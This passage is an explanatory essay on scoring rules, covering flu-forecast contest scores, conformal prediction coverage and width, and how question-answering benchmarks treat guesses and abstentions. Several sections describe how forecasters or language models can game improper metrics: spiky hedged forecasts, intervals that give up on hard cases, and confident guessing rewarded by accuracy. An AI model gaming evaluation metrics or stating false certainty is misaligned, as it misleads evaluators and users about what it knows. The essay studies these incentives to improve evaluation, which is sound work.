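To test whether the incentive mattered in practice, Bracher used Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2016–17 forecasts for the United States as a whole. The laboratory's method had performed very well over several years. Bracher treated each submitted forecast as the team's belief, calculated the report with the best expected score under that belief, and scored both against what happened.

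| Target | Original forecasts | Optimized forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Level one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Level two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Level three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Level four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak level | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The optimized forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The gain was largest one week ahead, where forecasters are usually most certain. The calculation guarantees a gain only if the original probabilities are right. If the laboratory's forecasts had already been too confident, sharpening them could have lowered the score. One team's national forecasts for one season cannot show how large the gain would be in general, but they do show that a team could have raised its score this way with real forecasts and real outcomes.

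The winning forecasts of the flu level one week ahead consisted of many separate spikes, with no probability on the values between them. A spike earned credit if the true value fell within five bins on either side, so the bins between spikes didn't need any probability of their own. The optimized onset forecasts had several peaks where the originals had one, and in a forecast from week 49 the most likely onset moved by a week. Bracher thought the spiky forecasts were unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

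### The case for a score that officials can read

Reich and colleagues had used the multibin score to assess several seasons of flu forecasts, and Bracher acknowledges that they had already mentioned it was improper. They replied to the letter in the same journal with *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, which discusses how useful different scoring rules are in public health.

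The multibin score can be converted into a probability that is useful to officials. Raising e to the power of a team's average score gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the team assigned to values within an acceptable distance of the truth. An average of −0.30 becomes 74%. The ordinary log score converts in the same way, but it gives the typical probability assigned to a single bin a tenth of a point wide, and few hospital decisions depend on a difference that small.

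This reading holds only for honest forecasts. Optimizing the Los Alamos forecasts raises the 74% to 83% without adding any knowledge about flu. Officials also read the forecasts as well as the scores. In Bracher's fourth example, an official would see a 91% chance of a peak in week 3 from a team that considers week 2 three times as likely as week 3.

Data revisions are an even weaker justification for the window. A team that expects revisions can spread its probability to allow for them, and the ordinary log score rewards it for estimating their size well.

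Interpretability is therefore a good reason to publish the multibin score, but not to rank teams by it. Bracher similarly proposes using a proper score for evaluation and adding measures that are easier for health experts to interpret. The two sides soon moved closer to agreement. Reich co-authored Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which says the multibin score is easier for practitioners to interpret but lists its impropriety as a disadvantage.

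### Hedging by teams that never meant to

Bracher strongly doubted that any participants had consciously gamed the score, and worried more about teams that might do so without noticing. Forecasters commonly tune their models by cross-validation. They hold back one past season, fit the model to the others, and score its forecasts for the held-back season. They repeat this for each season and keep the settings with the best average score. If they use the contest's metric for this, they will select whatever settings it rewards.

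Suppose peaks occur with the frequencies in the second row of the table of examples, and a team compares two versions of its model. One version's forecast matches those frequencies. The other's assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to weeks 3 to 5 and zero to weeks 2 and 6. Over many held-back seasons, the accurate version averages −0.447 and the overconfident one −0.375. The team keeps the overconfident version and may well believe that validation has shown it to be the better model, even though in one season out of six the peak falls in a week to which it assigned zero probability.

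At least one team guarded against this. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) combined several models and chose the weights using the ordinary log score, partly because it is proper. They also reported multibin scores but did not use them to choose the weights.

It is unclear whether other teams drifted into hedging, but the available evidence suggests that any drift was limited. The Los Alamos forecasts that Bracher plotted had single peaks, and a model already tuned to exploit the window would have had less left to gain. Bracher and colleagues also examined one-week-ahead forecasts from two other models in the same season. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time contained it 88% of the time for one model and every time for the other, so those forecasts were, if anything,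 too cautious. Cross-validation can only choose among the forecasts a model can produce. If the model's output is always smooth and single-peaked, cross-validation cannot select a row of spikes, but it can still select a narrower curve because that scores better. With a more flexible model, it could select more of the other shapes that exploit the window.

The risk extended beyond the contest's rankings. McGowan and colleagues describe a combined forecast for 2015–16 that was a simple average of the teams' submissions, so any hedging that many teams shared would have affected it too. In 2019, Bracher listed a dozen scientific papers that had adopted the multibin score, including one on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

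### What replaced the window

The contest dropped the window the same year, and from the 2019–20 season the score depended only on the probability given to the observed bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it. Under this rule, a team that believes weeks 3, 4 and 5 each have a one-third chance expects a score of −1.10 if it reports honestly. If it claimed to be certain of week 4, it would expect to score minus infinity, or −10 with the floor in CDC's rules, two times out of three.

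Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general repair that gives nearly the same result. The scorer treats the submitted forecast as the team's belief, finds the report with the best expected score under that belief, and grades that report instead. When averaging some forecast over neighboring bins gives exactly the team's belief, the repaired multibin score equals the ordinary log score plus a constant.

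*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* shows that the rules kept the floor of −10 after the change. Bracher and colleagues point out that this floor also makes the score improper. A team maximizes its expected score by stating zero for any outcome it considers less likely than about 1 in 8,100, because the floor limits the penalty if that outcome occurs. The expected gain is at most about 0.00005 for each such outcome, far less than the 0.03 to 0.11 that the window offered Los Alamos.

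But the ordinary log score counts only the observed bin, so a team that puts all its probability one bin away from the outcome scores the same as a team that misses by fifty bins. The organizers reasonably wanted to credit near misses, and a proper score can do that. The ranked probability score, which Bracher and colleagues discuss alongside its version for continuous quantities, turns a forecast of the peak week into a series of yes/no forecasts of whether the peak will have come by week 3, by week 4, and so on. It then adds up the Brier losses on these forecasts, and the sum is proper because the Brier score is proper.

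The ranked probability score gives credit for near misses by penalizing a nearby answer less than a distant one, but always more than the right one. A team that is certain of week 4 loses 1 if the peak comes in week 5, 2 if it comes in week 6 and 3 if it comes in week 7. The multibin score treated nearby answers as equally right, which left teams free to choose among them. Under the ranked probability score, a team that gives weeks 3, 4 and 5 a one-third chance each has an expected loss of 0.44 if it reports that belief and 0.67 if it claims to be certain of week 4.

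FluSight was interrupted during the COVID-19 pandemic and returned with forecasts of hospital admissions. CDC judges these with the weighted interval score, a proper score that also accounts for how far a forecast is from the actual value. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that 28 teams contributed forecasts from 36 models that season.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the contest using the weighted interval score for the hospital seasons and an exponentiated log score, which it calls a skill metric, for the seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20. Exponentiating a team's average log score does not change the order of the teams. Exponentiating each score before averaging would change it, because the reward for each forecast would then be the stated probability, which favours false certainty as the absolute error does. Skill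 figures also depend on the window. The 60% in CDC's onset example falls to 30% if only the observed week counts.

Reviewers can choose a new score, but they cannot change the forecasts that teams submitted years earlier. If they apply a proper score to the seasons from 2015–16 to 2018–19, a team that sharpened its forecasts to suit the rules of the time will look worse than it did then. If they keep the multibin score, the same team will look better informed than it was. Hines and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be more accurate the longer a team had taken part, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience probably helps teams predict flu, but under a multibin score it could also help them fit the metric.

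## Prediction intervals judged by coverage and width

When a forecast concerns a quantity, forecasters often state a range instead of a probability for every possible value, as teams in the flu contest now do for hospital admissions. A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with 90% probability. For a collection of intervals, evaluators usually report coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals, and mean width, which is the average distance between the intervals' lower and upper ends. For questions with separate possible answers, such as those on a multiple-choice exam, the equivalent of an interval is a prediction set, which lists the answers that the system has not ruled out. Its width is the number of answers in the set.

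A forecaster can keep coverage at exactly 90% and still reduce the mean width of their intervals by giving intervals that do not match their beliefs. They can then seem more knowledgeable than they are without seeming overconfident.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Developers often use conformal prediction, a family of methods that reach a chosen coverage with any model, to attach intervals and sets to a model's answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe a simple version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A developer fits a model, applies it to calibration cases held back from the fitting, and records the size of each error. For 90% coverage, the developer then finds a cut-off that about 90% of the errors do not exceed, which is the 90th smallest error if there are 99 calibration cases. Every new interval extends that far on either side of the model's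 prediction. For multiple-choice questions, the "error" can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The set then contains every option for which 1 minus its probability is within the cut-off.

If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new interval contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even for a very poor model, though its intervals will be wide. But the 90% is an average over all the cases that might arise, so it isn't guaranteed for a particular patient, for difficult questions or for intervals that happen to be narrow. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) explain in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, when cases vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% for each case without assumptions about the data would have to list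 every possible answer every time.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested conformal sets on two small language models and 7,743 medical exam questions. Coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. At the 90% target, however, the sets contained on average 63% to 89% of the options, and a random selection would reach the same coverage with 90% of them. The more accurate model's single-option sets, which look the most certain, were right only 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. That model's coverage also varied by subject, from 78% for surgery questions in Arabic to 96%.

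*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) puts conformal intervals around the marks given by an AI judge that handles both images and text. The intervals contained the human mark 99.8% of the time when the judge had matched it exactly, but only 5.7% of the time when the judge was four points off. Some decline is inevitable, because any interval around a prediction is more likely to miss when the prediction is far from the true value. The more serious problem is that the average width was nearly the same in both cases (2.98 and 2.89), so readers could not have used it to tell which marks to distrust.

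### Coverage without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing can reach 90% coverage by giving an interval that contains every possible value in a random 90% of forecasts and an empty interval in the rest. Checking the mean width does not always expose this strategy. *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) gives the example of a quantity between 0 and 1 that is usually near one end or the other. A forecaster who knows its distribution exactly gives the interval from 0.017 to 0.983, with a width of 0.966. The random strategy has the same coverage and a smaller mean width of 0.9.

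Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the strategy in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years", which gives 60% coverage. Another tells a random three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Coverage is still 60% (0.75 × 0.8), but the mean width falls from 4 years to 3.75. The width falls because raising coverage by a third, from 60% to 80%, widens the interval by only a quarter.

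Min and colleagues applied the trick to conformal intervals on ten datasets, and it shortened them on nine, by about 4% on a bike-rental dataset. They had added a constant error to the data to imitate a badly specified model, so the result does not show how often the trick would shorten intervals in ordinary use. The trick always lengthens the intervals when the conformal error scores follow a normal distribution. As a check, they propose running a method repeatedly on the same input and measuring how much the width varies. This detects empty intervals assigned at random, but it would miss a developer who used a fixed rule, such as giving an empty interval to every case with an ID number ending in 0.

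### Spending the permitted misses on hard cases

Forecasters who know which cases are hard can reduce their average interval width far more by missing those cases than by missing cases at random. Suppose a workshop predicts repair times. Routine repairs, which make up 90% of the total, are equally likely to take any time from 0 to 10 hours, and hard ones any time from 0 to 100 hours. Honest intervals leave out 5% at each end, so they run from 0.5 to 9.5 hours for routine repairs and from 5 to 95 hours for hard ones. The workshop could instead give the full range for routine repairs and the single value "50 hours" for hard ones.

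| | Honest intervals | Misses moved to hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, routine repairs | 90% | 100% |
| Coverage, hard repairs | 90% | 0% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean width (hours) | 17.1 | 9.0 |

With the second strategy, the workshop nearly halves the mean width by reporting perfect precision for the repairs it knows least about. The effect is less extreme but still large when the uncertainty is bell-shaped. If the standard deviation is 1 hour for routine repairs and 10 hours for hard ones, the narrowest intervals with 90% overall coverage cover 97% of routine repairs and 27% of hard ones. Their mean width is 4.6 hours, compared with 6.3 hours for honest intervals.

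Sadinle and colleagues prove the equivalent result for prediction sets. For a given overall coverage, the sets with the smallest average size include only the answers whose probability exceeds a single threshold. Misses are therefore more common in ambiguous cases, where no answer is very likely, and in rare classes. In one of their examples, 95% of cases belong to one class and 5% to another that partly overlaps it. At 90% overall coverage, the smallest sets contain the right label for about 94% of the common class and 9% of the rare one.

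Some of these optimal sets are empty, and empty sets also occur with language models. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports answer sets for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with a coverage target of 70%. Coverage was close to the target, and the average set contained 0.79 to 0.93 answers, depending on the model. So at least a fifth of the largest model's sets must have been empty. An empty set may be useful as a refusal to answer, but taken literally it rules out every answer, including the right one.

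*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) warns that comparing set sizes is also misleading when methods have different coverage. With Qwen3-8B answering trivia questions and a 90% coverage target, most methods produced sets of about 1.8 answers that included a correct answer for 81% of questions. A simple baseline's sets averaged 1.02 answers, but its coverage was 78%.

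One fix is to require 90% coverage separately for each group. Sadinle and colleagues do this for each class, and in the workshop example it would require 90% coverage for the hard repairs too. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and small groups provide little data for calibration. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease prediction, found that a method with separate calibration could shrink the interval for a rare subgroup to a fifth of the reference width while missing that subgroup's outcomes.

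### Criteria that combine coverage and width

Engineers have tried to merge the two figures into one. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues developed, is a loss that they applied to forecasts of electricity demand, prices and wind power. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) explains that it was meant to stop forecasters from raising coverage just by widening their intervals. If coverage reaches the target, the CWC equals the mean width. Otherwise,

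CWC = mean width × (1 + exp(η × shortfall)),

where the shortfall is the target minus the coverage and η is a positive number that the user chooses.

Pinson and Tastu devised their example to show that this criterion is improper. Both forecasters reach the target, so the uninformed one gets the lower, and therefore better, score of 0.9 against 0.966. A forecaster who always gives a single value does even better, with a CWC of 0, the best possible, while covering almost nothing, because the penalty multiplies a width of zero. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) published a reply in the same journal, *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) supports the criticism and recommends the interval score, described below.

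The criticism matters more because Khosravi and colleagues used the CWC to tune models as well as to evaluate them. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) reports that they also trained neural networks on a related loss. A later version of that loss counts only the widths of intervals that contain the outcome, to stop training from shrinking intervals that already miss. Even so, the review calls the loss heuristic and finds no theoretical guarantee for it. In the workshop example, the later version still favours abandoning the hard repairs, because the intervals that contain the outcome have a mean width of 17.1 hours under the honest strategy and 10 under the dishonest one.

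### The interval score

Winkler proposed a proper alternative in 1972. For an interval from l to u with a permitted miss rate of α (0.1 for a 90% interval), the interval score is a loss:

- u − l if the outcome y falls inside,
- u − l + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below l,
- u − l + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above u.

To find the best report, consider raising the upper end by a tiny amount. The width grows by that amount for certain. If the outcome lies above u, the penalty falls by 2/α times as much. The rate at which the expected loss changes is therefore

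1 − (2/α) × P(y > u),

which is zero when P(y > u) = α/2. The same argument for the lower end gives P(y < l) = α/2. The expected loss is convex in both ends, so this is its minimum. For a 90% interval, each unit of miss costs 20, and widening pays as long as the chance of an outcome beyond that end exceeds 5%. The best report is thus the pair of true 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below.

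This calculation applies to each case separately, so a forecaster gains nothing by being careful on easy cases and careless on hard ones. In the workshop example, the honest intervals have an expected loss of 18.05, compared with 59 for the dishonest ones. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the honest interval scores 0.98, compared with 1.65 for the full-or-empty strategy.

The penalty has to grow with the distance of the miss. If the workshop instead paid a fixed 50 for every miss, it would cover routine repairs in full at a cost of 10, but not the hard ones, because covering those costs 100 and missing them costs 50.

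The score assumes that the forecaster was asked for a central interval, with equal chances of a miss on each side. It also says nothing about how probability is spread within the interval. The weighted interval score, which Bracher and colleagues explain, addresses the second limitation by combining K intervals at different levels with the median m:

(1/(K + ½)) × (½|y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score at each level).

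Multiplying the interval score by α/2 cancels the 2/α, so at every level a miss adds exactly its distance from the interval to the score. Each unit of width adds 0.01 for a 98% interval and 0.45 for a 10% interval. Absolute error is an improper score for the probability of an event, but it is proper for a median, so every term rewards honesty and the weighted sum does too. With many evenly spaced levels, the sum approximates the continuous ranked probability score.

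Adding terms to the interval score can make it reward dishonest intervals. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a model with a reward that combines the weighted interval score with terms for coverage, width and large misses. The paper notes that rewarding coverage alone may produce excessively wide intervals, and that rewarding narrowness too strongly may produce too many misses. But the interval score already balances coverage against width. If a developer increases the width penalty for a 90% interval by half, the best-scoring report leaves a 7.5% probability beyond each end, making it an 85% interval. Unless the other terms cancel this effect, training will favour an interval that is too narrow.

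### Language models asked for intervals

Language models usually give intervals that are much too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models to estimate orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely improved coverage, with GPT-4o-mini's intervals containing 63% of answers at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. Conformal adjustment widened the intervals and restored coverage. It also reduced that model's interval score at the 99% level from 238 to 109. Lower scores are better, so the improvement in coverage outweighed the penalty for wider intervals.

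*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 larger models a news search tool and 1,000 questions about future quantities. None reached 90% coverage; Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The benchmark also applies the interval score to the logarithms of the values, so that questions with large numbers do not dominate. Taking logarithms preserves order, so reporting the true quantiles is still the best strategy. This score and coverage sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a clearly better interval score.

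The instructions also need to state the coverage level used for scoring. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out "90%", GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its loss rose from 7.3 to 11.4.

A model exploiting coverage and width would meet its overall coverage target, so these failures do not look like attempts to do that. Optimizing a model for a different score can still make the coverage of its intervals badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trained language models to predict numbers and built intervals from the spread of repeated answers. With a reward based on squared error, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by 0.42 on average, even after the spread was rescaled. With a reward for the whole distribution of answers, it was off by 0.03. This is probably because squared error rewards a model for giving its mean estimate every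 time, which removes the spread. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a training reward, which would avoid that problem.

The figures in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* would be easier to exploit. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as smoking and diabetes rates. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The study reports coverage and relative width separately, so a developer who tuned a model on both could shift its misses to the hard questions. It also scores only valid answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner used up a small reasoning budget and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, compared with 24% when it answered everything, because the questions it completed tended to be easier.

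## Question-answering tests that score guesses and abstentions

Every question-answering test needs a rule for scoring unanswered questions, such as the population questions that DeepSeek-Reasoner left unanswered. That rule determines whether a model gains by guessing or by abstaining.

Evaluators score SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, in several ways. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A question was included only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. The team estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the team's view, the ideal model answers as many questions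 correctly as possible and does not attempt those it is not confident about.

### Four scores for the same answers

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An answer with probability p of being right adds p to the expected number correct, and an abstention adds nothing, so any answer with a nonzero chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. Any date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so the model maximizes its expected accuracy by always stating a date, even though each one is almost certainly wrong.

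Accuracy if attempted is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions attempted. Another answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than the current score, so a model gains by dropping all but its surest answers. Suppose it is 99% sure of one answer and 90% sure of a thousand others. Its expected score is about 90% if it answers every question and 99% if it answers only the first. To get the higher score, it must claim not to know a thousand answers that it very probably knows.

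Wei and colleagues combine the two measures in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, a attempts and N questions,

F = 2c/(a + N).

Answering one more question always adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. If the answer has probability p of being right, the new expected score is (2c + 2p)/(a + N + 1). This is higher than the old score exactly when p > c/(a + N), which is half the old score, or F/2. As with Gilbert's first ratio for tornado warnings, the threshold depends on the model's own record, so a weaker model can gain from guesses that are less likely to be right.

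Wei and colleagues, crediting Adam Kalai of OpenAI, warn that the F-score always rewards a guess that is at least 50% likely to be right. The derivation shows that the threshold is F/2, which is usually far below one half, so the F-score also rewards much less likely guesses. Take a model with 90% confidence in its answers to 30 questions and 25% confidence in its answers to another 70. If it answers only the first group, the expected result is 27 right and 3 wrong, for an F-score of 41.5%. If it answers everything, the expected result is 44.5 right and 55.5 wrong, and the F-score rises to 44.5%.

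The F-score remains in use. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test to 1,000 questions after finding wrong labels, duplicates and an uneven choice of topics, but kept the F-score as the main score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6. At that level, answering instead of abstaining would have raised its score on average whenever the answer had more than a 28% chance of being right. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, in the UK government's test collection Inspect Evals, also reports the F-score, along with the rates of right, wrong and missing answers.

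The fourth approach gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The penalty scores below are points per 100 questions.

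| Score | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Accuracy if attempted | the ratio so far | 24% | 46% | undefined |
| F-score | half the F-score so far | 24% | 30% | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |

o4-mini ranks ahead only on accuracy, by two points, and it made nearly three times as many errors. In the first SimpleQA results, the ranking also depended on the metric. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and left 1% unanswered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35% unanswered. GPT-4o leads by nine points in accuracy but only three in F-score. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude ranks first, scoring −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

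Evaluators can also overcorrect by giving abstentions too much credit. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's version of *SimpleQA* counts a response as a success if it is correct or admits a lack of knowledge. Abstaining then earns as much as a correct answer without the risk of being wrong, so a model gains nothing by answering, even when it is certain. GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 74% under this rule, o4-mini would score 25%, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 100%.

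### What a penalty reveals about belief

With a penalty, a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its belief is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below, so the rule is proper. But it is not strictly proper, because answering or abstaining, like a yes/no tornado forecast, shows only which side of the threshold the belief was on. With a penalty of 3, a model could lose its ability to tell 76% from 99% and its score would not change.

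Engineers and examiners had worked out most of this long before language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with machines that sort patterns, such as printed characters, into classes and can reject doubtful ones, passing them to a person. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a rejection, and the most likely class has probability p of being correct, accepting that class has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The machine should therefore accept it only when p is at least 1 − r. When the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%, the same as with a penalty of 9 in SimpleQA. Chow derived the threshold from the penalties, but most benchmark designers have adopted a scoring rule without choosing the threshold it implies.

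Exam boards addressed this problem with "formula scoring", which deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong answer on a question with k options. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point on five-option questions until 2016. Under this rule, answering raises a student's expected score only if their chance of being right is above 1/k. A blind guess has exactly that chance, so it gains nothing on average. But a student who can rule out one of five options has a 25% chance and expects to gain a sixteenth of a point by guessing. Formula scoring therefore still rewards students for giving answers they think are probably wrong. A cautious student who leaves such questions blank scores lower on average than an equally knowledgeable student who guesses.

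The statistician Bruno de Finetti objected in 1965 that choosing a single option doesn't show a student's partial knowledge. He proposed that students assign a probability to every option and that examiners mark them with a quadratic score, from the same family as Brier's. Such a score is strictly proper, meaning that students maximize their expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but few schools wanted to run this kind of exam. Language models can easily write out probabilities, but most of their tests still resemble exams that score a single chosen option.

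### Why models guess, and who rewards it

Guessing starts in pretraining, before any benchmark is involved. Developers train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, using the log score. Because that score is strictly proper, the ideal result is a model whose probabilities match those of the text. Given the start of a sentence about an obscure person's birthday, such a model spreads its probability over many dates. The spread is an honest report of what the model has learned, but the model then has to write one date, which is almost certainly wrong.

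Kalai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, turn this into a lower bound on errors. Any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, provided that the model is calibrated in a weak sense and false statements far outnumber valid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets capital cities wrong, since they appear many times.

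The bound applies only to pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so more thoroughly because developers judge the result by accuracy. They examined ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Nine gave no credit, or virtually none, for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even under its rubric, a reply that doesn't help with the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing made-up facts scores 5 or 6. They argue that a test designed to catch made-up facts can do little if a developer's main scores all reward guessing over abstaining.

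This evidence bears more directly on incentives than on behaviour. It does not show that any developer rejected a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions and was two points less accurate than its predecessor, so commercial pressure evidently allows some caution.

### Stating the penalty in the question

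Kalai and colleagues' remedy is the "open rubric", a question that includes the grading rules for errors and abstentions. Deducting L marks for an error gives the same incentives as awarding L/(1 + L) of a mark for abstaining, so the prompt can describe either scheme. They mostly used the second, since "abstaining earns 75% credit" makes the confidence threshold for answering obvious.

Without such a statement, the model has to guess how much caution the examiner wants. The right level depends on the use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while one about how many people an elevator can carry may do a great deal. A model that sensibly answers only when it is at least 75% confident will score below a model with a lower threshold if the penalty is 1, and below one with a higher threshold if the penalty is 9.

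Accuracy comparisons can mislead when the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule. In a rerun of the two small OpenAI models with the bare questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and told the models to guess, o4-mini got 20.2% and GPT-5-mini 21.8%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, could answer slightly more questions correctly, but it scored lower on the bare questions because it tended to abstain.

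GPT-5-mini's F-score was 23.4% before the instruction, so extra answers would raise it only if more than half that percentage, 11.7%, were right. With the instruction, the model attempted another 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, which means 9.4% of the extra answers were right. Its F-score fell to 22.0%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, its score would have fallen from −5 to −55 points per 100 questions.

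The main experiment in the paper tests whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues tested this safeguard on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the safeguard, followed by the average score with it.

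| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

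The check improves every score when the rule is stated but lowers every model's accuracy when it is not, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard the check.

The first two columns are not quite comparable, however. A model told that abstaining earns nothing should never abstain, so in that condition the experimenters had it choose the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore measures the value of a second attempt. A check that let the model abstain would still have reduced accuracy, as it must under any rule that gives abstentions no credit.

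The third column also complicates the case for open rubrics. A penalty of 1 favours the check for all four models even when they aren't told about it, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive. Stating the penalty also lets models adapt. Grok 4's unaided score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted in the other direction, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess.

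The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had in effect asked the models to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. The check raised the scores at these penalties too. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, has a small example of the same failure. A leading open-source model was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

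Negative scores of this kind help distinguish overconfidence from ignorance. A model can score zero by abstaining on every question, however little it knows, so it scores below zero only by answering questions it should have skipped.

### Objections to open rubrics

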